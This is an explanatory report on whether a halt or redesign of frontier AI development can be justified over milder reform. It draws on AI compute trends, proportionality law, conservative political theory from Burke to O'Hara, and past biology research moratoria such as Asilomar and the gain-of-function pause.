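# Can halting or redesigning frontier AI development be justified over less radical reform?

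## The question and the test

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write, program and carry out long tasks in many fields. A handful of companies do most of the work of building them. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want those companies to stop, to stop above a certain level, or to build a different kind of AI. A common reply is that nobody has yet shown that milder measures would fail, and that society should not adopt drastic ones until somebody has. The strength of that reply depends partly on facts about AI and partly on an old question in political thought about what people who want drastic change must show those who would rather start with a small one.

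### What frontier AI development is

Developers train a frontier model rather than writing down the steps by which it should reach an answer. Herbosch explains for lawyers in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that developers give the system a way to adjust itself until its outputs fit the statistical patterns in a very large body of data. During training, a language model predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the real fragment, adjusts its internal numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The method works, but even the developers can neither fully predict nor fully explain how the resulting system behaves, and much of the worry about frontier AI starts from this.

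Engineers measure a training run's compute, the total computation it uses, in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, because developers use more and better chips and run them for longer. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of by July 2026, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

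Compute also matters because outsiders can see it more easily than they can see ideas. A data centre can draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. People who want to limit AI development therefore look first at chips and the size of training runs. But a cap that counted only a model's main training run would miss post-training, the refinement done after that run, and the rest of a company's research and development. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment, gains come increasingly from post-training. Epoch AI also separates the compute for a final training run from what a company spends on research and development as a whole.

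Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the laboratories inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15%. So more than half of the world's AI chips were used for something other than frontier development, and their owners could in principle have switched some of them to it. In October 2026, the best model that anyone could download, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was also only six or seven months behind the leading closed models, at least on the index of hacking ability in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

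Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models. In a mild form, models write code and run experiments for human researchers. At the extreme, each generation would design the next with no human involvement. This matters to the choice between mild and drastic measures because, if models arrive faster, people have less time to notice that a reform is failing and replace it.

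### Moratorium, redesign and lesser reform

A moratorium (or halt, or pause) is a stop to a defined kind of AI development, for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. A familiar example is the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In American law, the word has a nearly opposite use. The "AI moratorium" that Herbosch discusses was a proposed ten-year freeze on state laws about AI, which the Senate struck out 99 to 1 in July 2025.

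Redesign changes who builds frontier AI or what kind of system they build. Moving all frontier training from competing companies into one international laboratory would be a redesign, even if the work never paused.

Less radical reform leaves current developers and methods in place and changes the rules on disclosure, testing, audits or liability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and manage their risks. Herbosch favors even narrower reform, arguing that a few procedural duties, mainly good documentation and clear accountability, would provide most of the safety benefit with little harm to innovation.

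### The insufficiency test

The rule that this report calls the insufficiency test allows a radical measure only if someone has shown that less disruptive reform is not enough. The test has a long history in conservative thought, from Edmund Burke to the contemporary theorist Kieron O'Hara. People who appeal to it seldom say what would show that reform is not enough, and they use the same words for at least three different demands. The labels below are this report's own and serve only to distinguish those demands.

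The *strict version* of the test requires that lesser reform be tried and fail before anyone may go further. Its appeal is that an actual failure is hard to fake, while forecasts of failure are easy to make, especially for people who wanted the drastic measure all along. But whether the requirement is reasonable depends on what failure would involve. If companies evade a disclosure law, the failure is public and does modest harm, and a legislature can amend the law. If the reform fails by allowing the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, the evidence comes too late to be useful.

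The *forecast version* requires good evidence that lesser reform would fail, without waiting for the failure. The European Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1998, when it ruled on a ban on exports of British beef during the BSE ("mad cow") epidemic. It held that authorities facing an uncertain health risk may act before the risk's reality and seriousness are fully apparent. The parallel is imperfect because the court was dealing with uncertainty about the harm, while the forecast version also concerns uncertainty about whether a reform such as an audit would contain it. For AI, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for evidence-based policy that looks beyond harms already observed. It cites oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data while important policy choices were open, although it does not attribute the same motives to AI developers. The forecast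 version faces a related problem, since AI companies hold much of the evidence on whether reform would fail. A lesser reform, compulsory disclosure, may therefore be needed before anyone can meet the standard.

Under a *plain comparison*, one weighs the expected benefits and drawbacks of every option and chooses the best, with no special burden on any of them. Strictly speaking, this rejects the insufficiency test, but many people who say "consider the milder options first" would accept a plain comparison if pressed.

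### Proportionality: the same demand in court

Judges in many countries apply a similar test, called proportionality review, when a government restricts somebody's rights. It has four steps. The measure must have a legitimate and sufficiently important aim. It must be suitable, meaning rationally connected to that aim, and necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Finally, it must strike a fair balance between its harm to the people affected and its benefit to the community. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) traces the British wording to the 1986 Canadian judgment *R v Oakes*.

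In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court applied the steps to a severe measure with a doubtful effect. Britain had frozen the businessman Eugene Shvidler's worldwide assets as part of its sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Shvidler argued that the freeze had almost no chance of affecting the war. The majority upheld it. They held that a measure need not achieve its aim alone, but the government must show that it makes some plausible contribution, and that a vital aim can justify a less direct connection. On necessity, they asked whether a milder measure would have served "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective", and Shvidler's lawyers could not name one.

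Two points carry over to AI. First, the necessity step is much closer to the forecast version than to the strict one, because the judges did not require ministers to try a milder measure first and accepted that security decisions rest on uncertain assessments of the future. Second, a milder reform counts as an alternative only if it would achieve the aim reasonably well.

Governments can also undermine their case for a severe measure by accepting a milder one in similar cases. The UK Supreme Court recalled the *Belmarsh* litigation, which concerned a law that allowed the detention of foreign terrorism suspects but not British ones. Ministers evidently thought ordinary policing was enough for the British suspects, and could not explain why it was not enough for the foreign ones. Similarly, a legislature that accepted audits for one group of AI developers would struggle to defend a ban on a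 comparable group.

Suitability deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the radical measure itself must meet it. Showing that reform is too weak does not show that a halt would work. The courts' standard for suitability is arguably too low to borrow, since British judges leave ministers a wide margin in foreign policy and can find a measure lawful even if it is unwise. A useless sanction mostly hurts its target, but a halt that some developers evade could leave everybody less safe than before.

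### A worked example

In an invented example, a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, and the chance of it under lesser reform is 3%. A halt that holds would cut the chance to 1%, but would cause a loss of 1% of L through delayed medicines, lost income and so on. The example leaves out any losses from the lesser reform and treats the loss from the halt as the same whether or not it holds.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Cost of the measure | Total expected cost |
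|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser reform | 3% | none | 3% of L |
| Halt that holds | 1% | 1% of L | 2% of L |
| Halt that holds half the time and otherwise leaves 3% | 2% | 1% of L | 3% of L |
| Halt that holds half the time and otherwise leaves 5% | 3% | 1% of L | 4% of L |

A halt is better than reform if it is certain to hold. If it has only a 50% chance of holding, and failure returns the world to the 3% risk, the two options are equally good. If failure instead leaves the world worse off than no halt would have, because rivals kept building in secret and with less care, reform is better.

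More generally, let p be the chance that the halt holds and f the risk that remains if it does not. The halt's total expected cost, as a share of L, is p × 1% + (1 − p) × f + 1%. Reform leaves a 3% risk in every row, so the halt beats it only if p is above one half when f is 3%, or above three quarters when f is 5%. The case against reform is the same throughout, but whether the halt is better depends on how well it works.

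The three readings treat the table differently. Under a plain comparison, one picks the option with the smallest number in the last column. The forecast version also requires someone to produce good evidence for the 3% before the halt is eligible, and in real disputes over AI, people cannot agree on such figures. The strict version would rule out the halt in the second row too, despite its lower number, until reform had been tried and had failed. In the third row the options tie, so the outcome depends only on the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses if neither can establish its case. Under any version of the insufficiency test, that side is the halt.

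### Precaution and permission

The discussion so far is about which restriction should come first. There are two rival default answers to the separate question of whether a new technology needs any restriction before it has done harm.

The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying action. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applies this to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), the policy analyst Adam Thierer describes the principle as treating innovation as "guilty until proven innocent", so that the developer must prove a product safe. This description fits some regimes better than others. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that in the European Union, makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives carry that burden, while for most other products consumers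 must demonstrate the danger unless the authorities shift the burden in a particular case. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found that most experts do not think the principle by itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

Under permission, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict AI development. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would let innovation proceed until it demonstrably causes harm, and then leave the response to the general law of injury, contract and consumer protection. On this view, even less radical reform is premature if it is a special statute for AI. Dickinson argues that lawmakers cannot gather the scattered knowledge they would need, that large companies end up shaping the rules meant for them, and that rules for a fast-moving technology are out of date when they arrive. The last point is a reason for some doubt about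 compute limits. If the largest training run grows fivefold each year, a threshold set at the size of this year's largest run would be a fifth the size of next year's.

But remedying harm afterwards requires a working court, a defendant who can pay and a loss that money can compensate. The past scares Dickinson recounts, over printing presses, elevators and comic books, never put these conditions in doubt. Thierer coined the phrase "permissionless innovation" for the default of allowing new technology and remedying harm later. He accepts precaution where harm would be catastrophic or irreversible, and gives autonomous weapons as an example. So the two camps disagree less about principle than about whether frontier AI falls under this exception.

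Someone who supports precaution can also accept the insufficiency test. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), for example, accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response to a risk. It also calls for regulators to consider less restrictive measures that give equivalent protection, and for precautionary measures to be reviewed as the science develops.

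Any proposal to halt or redesign frontier AI therefore has to face four questions:

1. What harm do its supporters fear, and would people survive it well enough to learn from it?
2. What lesser measure was available at the time?
3. What shows that the lesser measure falls short: a failure that has already happened, evidence for a forecast, or only a suspicion?
4. Would the radical measure work, and could people undo it if it turned out to be a mistake?

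## The conservative rule for radical change

The best-known arguments for the insufficiency test concern governments, and they begin with the French Revolution. In May 1789 Louis XVI convened the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners. By November it had become a National Assembly and confiscated the lands of the Catholic Church. In London the minister Richard Price praised these events in a sermon and claimed that England's revolution of 1688 had given the people a right to choose their governors, to remove them for misconduct and to frame a new government.

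Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of Parliament, answered Price in November 1790 with *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. He wrote to persuade as well as to explain. In the foreword to *Select Works of Edmund Burke* (1999), Francis Canavan writes that Burke feared Price's doctrine would bring a similar revolution to Britain.

### Burke's argument

Burke's case rests on the limits of what any one person can know about the institutions they live under. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* compares this view to the English common law, which Burke had studied. Judges built that law over centuries, one decision at a time, and no single person could now reconstruct all the experience that went into it. Burke thought much the same of a constitution. He wrote that each person's own stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital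 of nations and of ages".

On this view, a critic can usually see what is wrong with an old institution but may miss some of what it does well, because nobody wrote that down. Somebody who designs a replacement from first principles will therefore leave things out without knowing it. However, the historian Iain Hampsher-Monk, whom the encyclopedia quotes, finds Burke's fear of individual reason much clearer than his belief in collective wisdom. Even if individuals know little, it doesn't follow that institutions embody a great deal, since some may have lasted because they suited powerful people.

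Burke next complained that radicals treat their own designs as infinitely valuable and the existing state as "of no estimation". He thought such people stop caring whether the present government does its job well, and may even prefer that it does badly, since that brings the revolution closer. He described political reasoning as a kind of moral arithmetic, in which one weighs goods against each other and sometimes must choose between evils. On this view, a fault in the constitution should be weighed in proportion to its seriousness, against everything that works.

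Burke then applied this to the removal of a king. He wrote that no rule can fix the exact point at which obedience should end, and that the decision depends more on "probable consequences" than on rights. He thought revolution should be considered only when a government has already gone badly wrong and its future looks as bad as its past. Even then, it is "the very last resource of the thinking and the good".

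If "last" means last in time, Burke held the strict version of the insufficiency test, and people must try every milder remedy before they revolt. If it means last in order of preference, they need only good grounds for thinking that milder remedies would fail. The second reading fits the surrounding text better, because Burke required past abuse and a bad outlook but not a series of failed reforms. He is therefore best understood as holding the forecast version, with the added condition that serious harm has already happened.

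Burke thought France failed the test because less drastic reform was available. The old French constitution had decayed, but he compared it to a castle that still had its foundations and some of its walls, and he thought the French could have repaired it. Alexis de Tocqueville, who shared much of Burke's dislike of the Revolution, disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the absolute monarchy had already destroyed the old constitution, leaving the French no working one to restore. The two men could have accepted the same rule about revolutions and still judged this one differently, because they disagreed about whether reform could have worked.

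Burke's reputation owes a lot to his forecasts. He warned of the gallows three years before the Terror, and of military rule well before Napoleon. He was less reliable on detail. E. J. Payne, in an 1875 introduction to the *Select Works*, credits the main predictions but notes that Burke wrongly believed the French would mark out their new districts in straight lines with surveying instruments. The predictions are good evidence that the Revolution was dangerous, but much weaker evidence that a repaired monarchy would have turned out well, since nobody got to see one. Thomas Paine, who had been Burke's friend, complained that Burke pitied the plumage and forgot the dying bird. He thought Burke's arithmetic left out the harm the old order did to ordinary people.

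### The exceptions Burke allowed

Burke accepted the need for some change. He wrote that a state "without the means of some change" has no means of conserving itself and may lose the parts of its constitution it most wants to keep. Telling people that revolution is a last resort is reasonable only if they can try something else first.

His main example of a justified exception was the revolution of 1688, in which English political leaders replaced the Catholic king James II with his Protestant daughter Mary and her husband, William of Orange. Burke called accepting William an act of necessity for anyone who did not want James back or the country deluged in blood. He also thought Parliament had kept the change as small as it could, altering only the "peccant part", the diseased part that had made action necessary. The crown moved to a different branch of the same family, while the hereditary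 monarchy, the Lords and the Commons all survived, and the surviving institutions made the change. Nor did Parliament turn the exception into a general right to depose kings, as Price claimed it had.

Burke's argument involves some special pleading. He admired the drafters of the settlement for throwing a "politic, well-wrought veil" over the break in the succession, so part of the continuity he praised was presentation. The idea of a diseased part is also broad enough that a French revolutionary could have applied it to the monarchy and the privileges of the Church and the nobility, and replied that the Assembly was removing exactly that. Burke would presumably have answered that a country needs enough healthy institutions left to rebuild the rest.

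The historian Richard Bourke (2018), in *What is conservatism?*, shows that Burke defended a right of armed insurrection against despotic rule in both America and India, when most opinion in Britain was against it. Bourke considers this consistent with Burke's attack on the French Revolution. Burke and the colonists of 1775 wanted to restore the arrangement that existed before Britain tried to raise revenue from the colonies, whereas the French revolutionaries wanted a new regime.

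Bourke gives four reasons for Burke's hostility to the French Revolution:

- Its leading figures rejected every customary basis for the authority of government.
- The seizure of the Church's wealth put all property in doubt.
- Hostility to Christianity would, he thought, make social life unworkable.
- The National Assembly was gathering power to itself and destroying mixed government, in which king, nobles and commons check one another.

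The last of these is the most useful outside the eighteenth century. Burke valued opposed interests because they slow rash decisions and force people to compromise. A revolution that removes them also removes the means of noticing and correcting its mistakes. The American rebellion led to a long war, so Burke cannot have distinguished the two cases by violence. In 1791 he publicly defended the principles of the new American constitution.

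America is also the case where Burke came closest to applying the strict version. About ten years of protest separated the Stamp Act, Britain's tax on the colonists' printed paper, from the Declaration of Independence. Burke spent part of that time urging Parliament to conciliate the colonists, a milder remedy that the government did not adopt. But he never said that protest and a refused remedy must come before a revolution, and the revolution of 1688 did not follow that sequence so neatly.

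### Oakeshott on loss and gain

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott (1901–1990) gave a fuller account of the knowledge that Burke thought reformers lacked. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016) explains, he distinguished technical knowledge, which consists of facts and rules that a beginner can learn and apply, from traditional knowledge, which people acquire only by taking part in an activity. Applying even a simple rule like "no vehicles in the park" requires judgment about what counts as a vehicle. Oakeshott used "rationalism" to mean the belief that people can reach demonstrably correct answers to practical questions by applying rules or calculating consequences. He thought that rationalists take their principles from an existing practice, forget where the principles came from, and then try to substitute them for the practice.

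In his essay "On Being Conservative" (1956), Oakeshott argued that an innovation is certain to bring a loss, because people give up something they already know how to use and enjoy, but that any gain is only possible, because nobody has lived with the replacement yet. He concluded that the innovator has to show that the change will probably do more good than harm. He preferred fixing a specific defect to trying to improve life in general, and he preferred slow change, with pauses to look at the results. He also wanted people to make a change when it is most likely to stay within its intended limits.

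The asymmetry is real, but it is a weaker argument against radical change than it seems. A certain loss can be small, and it may be worth accepting for a likely and much larger gain. And when a familiar arrangement is already falling apart, people will lose it even if they leave it alone, so the loss can't count against the innovator alone.

Oakeshott's position is closest to the forecast version. He wanted the innovator to make a case in advance that the change would be beneficial, and he favored small remedies because their effects are easier to foresee and contain. He did not require that the small remedy fail first. His attack on rationalism also limits how much anyone can ask of the innovator. If, as he believed, political arguments are only ever more or less convincing, then nobody could prove on any subject that reform would fail.

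He was also suspicious of fixed rules on his own side. He remarked that a plan to resist all economic planning belongs to the same style of politics as the planning it opposes. An insufficiency test that allowed no exceptions would be open to the same criticism.

### O'Hara's two principles

In *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, Kieron O'Hara (2016) brings this tradition closer to an explicit rule. He sets out two principles and argues that neither is enough on its own.

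Under the knowledge principle, O'Hara holds that "both data and theories about society are highly uncertain" because society and its institutions are highly complex and keep changing. They change partly because they shape their members, who shape them in return.

The change principle assumes that people typically undervalue the current state of society and that nobody can fully know the effects of a social innovation in advance. O'Hara infers that social change always risks destroying beneficial institutions and norms, and that nobody can guarantee it will achieve its aims. Societies should therefore be risk-averse about social change, and innovators, rather than their opponents, should bear the burden of proof. Change should ideally be incremental, reversible where possible, and rigorously evaluated before the next step.

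O'Hara needs the second principle, that people undervalue what they have, because uncertainty alone does not favor caution. A politician who has no idea what a policy will do might adopt it anyway because it could turn out better than expected. O'Hara supports the principle with Burke's observation that critics can hardly find defects in something that has never existed. Someone who judges society by a single goal, such as equality or liberty, will always find that it falls short and will tend to overlook what else it does well.

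This is a good argument against people who compare the present with an ideal. It is less effective against people who want only to escape a particular harm, because they may value present society highly and fear losing it. The knowledge principle also applies to modest proposals. If theories about society are highly uncertain, so is the theory that a modest reform will be enough. The main reasons to prefer a modest reform are that people can observe its effects and reverse it, but some modest reforms don't have those advantages.

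O'Hara does not think the principles always favor leaving things as they are. Quoting T. S. Eliot, he says that people need the strength to make a decision as well as to defer one, and he accepts that doing nothing has risks too. His example is Syria in 2016, during its civil war. Nobody could be confident that a given innovation would improve Syria, and the uncertainty was presumably greater than in a peaceful country. But there was much less to ruin, so a conservative might welcome a change in Syria that they would oppose in Luxembourg.

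Suppose, for illustration, that a change has a one-in-four chance of destroying the institutions it touches, and that its expected benefit is worth 10 units. If those institutions are worth 100 units to the people who live under them, the expected loss is 25, which outweighs the benefit. If they are worth only 8, the expected loss is 2, and the change is worth making, even though the uncertainty is the same. O'Hara would distrust these figures, because he doubts that anyone can calculate such balances with certainty, but his argument requires only the rough comparison. The innovator carries the burden of proof in both countries, but it is easier to meet in Syria.

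The example concerns a place that is already in a terrible state. A society that works well today but faces a future disaster is a harder case because one has to decide whether its status quo includes its future, and O'Hara's principles don't settle that. Burke's formula, which covers both the past and the prospect ahead, would count a bad future but would also require a bad past.

Of the three authors, O'Hara comes closest to the strict version. If people must evaluate each step before taking the next, the evidence for a bigger step normally comes from having tried a smaller one. But O'Hara qualifies this with "ideally" and "where possible", and the Syrian example would make no sense if a society always had to work through the small steps first. O'Hara treats trying the lesser reform as the normal way to gather evidence in a society that functions tolerably well, but accepts that a forecast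 can be enough in one that doesn't.

### An attitude to change or a set of values

The political theorist Martin Beckstein objects that nothing in this makes a person a conservative. Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin distinguish adjectival conservatives, who share other people's values but pursue them more cautiously, from substantive conservatives, who hold some value that other people do not. O'Hara defends the adjectival kind as genuine conservatism, while Beckstein thinks that only the substantive kind qualifies. *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind* (O'Hara 2014) quotes Beckstein's view that conservatism means valuing the status quo "because it is the status quo".

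Beckstein proposes a test for people who oppose innovation when its results are uncertain, which is to imagine that the uncertainty largely disappears. Someone who then becomes an enthusiastic innovator was only cautious, while someone who still resists must be attached to the existing order. O'Hara replies that nobody can run this test, because uncertainty about society never disappears. But the quality of the status quo can vary, and the adjectival conservative becomes more willing to accept change as things get worse, as the theory predicts.

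Beckstein also describes Hilda, a communist who joins Germany's Christian Democrats because she believes her own party's policies would only delay the revolution. She resists change and avoids risk for tactical reasons, but nobody would call her a conservative. O'Hara agrees, and says his principles exclude her because she has no doubts about her theory of society and sees little worth preserving in the present one.

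O'Hara makes a similar point about a Soviet official who resists reform in the late 1980s. She might fear for her own privileges, or she might think that the existing bureaucracy does some things well and that rapid change could end in botched privatization followed by a new tyranny. She is reasoning as a conservative only in the second case, although she might vote the same way in both. The difference matters when someone appeals to the insufficiency test. A person who applies the test sincerely should be able to say what evidence would change their mind, while an official who is protecting her job has no such evidence in mind.

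What each view implies about evidence matters more here than which side is right about the word "conservative". On O'Hara's account, a strong enough case that reform will fail, or that the status quo is worse than people thought, should reduce a conservative's resistance to radical change. On Beckstein's account, it may not reduce it by much. If existing arrangements have value simply because they exist, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued of existing things that are already valuable, then losing them counts against change even when everybody knows exactly what will replace them. This view fits most easily into a plain comparison that also counts the value of what already exists, and it supports no particular version of the insufficiency test.

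O'Hara objects that it is hard to say what belongs in this extra entry. Some existing things are horrible, and it would be odd to value them for existing. It is also not obvious which period counts as the status quo. During the Roman festival of Saturnalia, masters served their slaves, but presumably no Roman conservative wanted to preserve that week's arrangements. Choosing which parts of the present deserve protection requires some reason beyond the fact that they exist.

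### Whether the rule is really Burke's

Bourke's more basic objection is that there was no Burkean doctrine for O'Hara or anyone else to inherit. Burke was a Whig who spent nearly his whole career in opposition and much of it on programs of reform. In 1782 he drafted a bill to reduce the patronage that the crown used to win over members of Parliament. He also proposed to overhaul how the East India Company was held accountable. He did oppose some reforms, such as shorter parliaments, but Bourke thinks he had respectable reasons, including a fear that frequent elections would give ministers more control over legislation. Burke also placed justice above precedent. According to the historian Emily Jones, whom Bourke cites, British conservatives adopted Burke as a founder only in the 1880s, although other historians date this to the 1830s.

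Bourke doubts that a preference for gradual change is distinctively conservative. Reforming liberals and socialists share it, and Karl Popper, a leading advocate of piecemeal reform, could be described as either. Some self-described conservatives, including part of the German right after the First World War, have wanted a revolution.

Peter King disputes this picture of Burke. In *Only Conserve*, he argues that placing Burke on the side of progress seriously misunderstands him, and he objects to people using the line about the means of change to do so. Bourke has the better evidence on the historical point, because he can cite bills, speeches and campaigns over several decades. But a reformer can also be cautious about how to reform, and Burke's record in Parliament is compatible with what he wrote about revolution being the last resource.

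The objection weakens the claim that O'Hara's principles come from a conservative tradition more than it weakens the principles themselves. O'Hara offers them as a pattern of reasoning that a socialist or a feminist might follow on a given occasion, so Burke's party hardly affects their merit. But nobody can defend the insufficiency test just by appealing to tradition. Its defenders have to show that people undervalue what they have, and that small steps reveal in time whether larger ones are needed. Bourke himself supports no version of the test. He hopes that a sceptical history of conservatism will free people to evaluate policies on their own terms, regardless of party or ideology. Of the three versions, a plain comparison is closest to this approach.

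## Research moratoria in biology

Biologists and their funders have tried halting particular kinds of research several times since 1974. Those halts show who obeys a moratorium, how long it lasts and what replaces it. They were much smaller changes than the changes to whole societies that Burke and O'Hara had in mind when they argued for caution.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put this "recombinant DNA" into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease outside the laboratory. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the American debate, recounts how scientists at a 1973 conference decided to make their worries public. In July 1974, the Stanford biologist Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to voluntarily put off certain experiments.

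The letter named two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the first gave bacteria a type of drug resistance that their species did not have. The second linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. *Trust in Science*, which compares the episode with later debates over gene editing, adds that the first category also covered genes for bacterial toxins. Berg and the other signatories wrote that a third kind of work, joining animal DNA to plasmids, should "not be undertaken lightly". Other research in molecular biology continued.

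The full halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines for the work it paid for. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them, and NIH prohibited a few experiments. It began loosening the guidelines in the late 1970s, as researchers gained experience and the feared harm did not appear. A version still applies, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cover all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research.

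The letter had no legal force, but scientists generally complied. One reason is that the people asking for the halt would otherwise have done the experiments themselves. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, pioneers of gene cloning. Another reason is that the halt was short and came with a plan for ending it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how Charles Weissmann and Lennart Philipson, two European researchers who expected to use the technique, reacted to early news of the letter. They asked the European Molecular Biology Organization for safety recommendations and for special laboratories for risky work, so they were already planning how to proceed.

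Nobody had tried milder rules first because the technique was too new for any to exist, and the halt gave scientists time to write them. Berg's group argued that nobody yet knew what containment was needed. They therefore met neither the strict nor the forecast version of the insufficiency test, since they had no failed reform to cite and did not argue that containment would fail. A plain comparison of the harms supports them fairly easily. At worst, an altered microbe might have caused an epidemic or spread cancer before anyone understood the cause, whereas the halt delayed work by a few months and scientists could end it at any time.

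Admirers treat Asilomar as a model of self-restraint. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the conference with helping to keep research from outpacing the understanding of risk. Scientists stopped, wrote rules and started again, as the organizers of the halt wanted, but it is less clear that the halt prevented any harm. If the experiments were as safe as later experience suggests, they might have gone just as well without the halt, though nobody could have known that in 1974.

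Critics reply that Asilomar left out the public and narrowed the debate to safety. *A Controversy On Tape* lists three questions open at the time: whether the new organisms endangered public health, whether it was ethical to move genes between species, and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of people. The conference dealt with the first. Many people were already worried about the third, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows. In 1973 the journal *Medical World News* ran a long article assuring readers that human genetic engineering meant new medical treatments and "No Brave New World".

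The critics are right about who attended. Some lawyers and physicians came, but most of those deciding when to resume the research wanted to resume it, and nobody represented the people living near the laboratories. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own halt on some of the work at local universities while a panel of citizens reviewed it. The narrow agenda, though, probably helps explain why the scientists agreed so quickly. In a few days they could match types of laboratory to types of experiment, but they could hardly have settled the ethics of altering human beings. That question came back four decades later with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. *Trust in Science* notes that scientists again published a call for a ban on certain uses and then held a conference.

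### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is harmless, but some virologists make viruses deadlier or more contagious to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2011 two teams caused a dispute by altering H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days, and later extended the halt to about a year.

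This time the American government tried milder rules. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a March 2012 policy that required a review of risks and benefits for certain federally funded experiments on 15 dangerous agents. In February 2013 the health department set seven conditions for funding work that could make H5N1 spread among mammals. Epstein considers the most important to be that the virus could also arise in nature, because a virus that would never otherwise exist can threaten people only if the research itself goes wrong.

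In 2014, federal laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax instead of inactivated samples, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. On October 17, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS, or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals.

The sequence of mild rules, a failure and then a halt resembles the strict version of the test, but none of the accidents involved an enhanced virus, so they did not show that the 2013 conditions had failed. Some of the country's best-equipped laboratories had made basic mistakes, which is good evidence that careful procedures would sometimes fail with enhanced viruses too. One such failure could cause a pandemic. Societies can survive a pandemic and learn from it, as they did with COVID-19, but a great many people die.

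The pause affected few projects but lasted longer than officials expected. The U.S. Government (2014) explained that NIH had initially identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. The government stopped work under contracts and asked researchers with grants to pause voluntarily. An agency head could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports, from an interview with the NIH director Francis Collins, that the pause affected 21 projects and that 10 of them later received exceptions. Officials expected the policy review to take 12 months, but it took 38 and included two symposia, a contractor's study of risks and benefits, an advisory board's report and guidance from the White House.

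The framework that ended the pause in December 2017 required the health department to separately review research likely to create a highly contagious and highly virulent human pathogen. Reviewers had to consider, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. This is an insufficiency test with the burden reversed, because the scientist proposing the dangerous experiment has to show that safer ones are not enough.

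Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, thinks that even this rule allows too much research, because a different experiment can serve the same values without addressing the same question. For example, work on a broader flu vaccine might protect as many people as learning which mutations help a virus spread. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright doubted that the benefits of gain-of-function research outweighed the harm. Collins told Scientific American (*U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*) that the new policy was not a major change, because NIH had continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments during the moratorium.

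The more damaging criticism is that the framework reviewed very few projects. Epstein counts only four in about seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed. The framework also applied only to federally funded work, and Epstein points out that the executive branch cannot regulate private research without authority from Congress.

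In 2024 the government published a broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and write stricter rules, so nobody found out whether the 2024 policy would have worked. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that 40 projects remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

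The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible or drug-resistant pathogen, if it could seriously harm society. Borderline projects need a recommendation from a new independent review body. The suspension continues until that body exists and agencies have issued their guidance. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance and another gives them 180, with the later deadline in January 2027.

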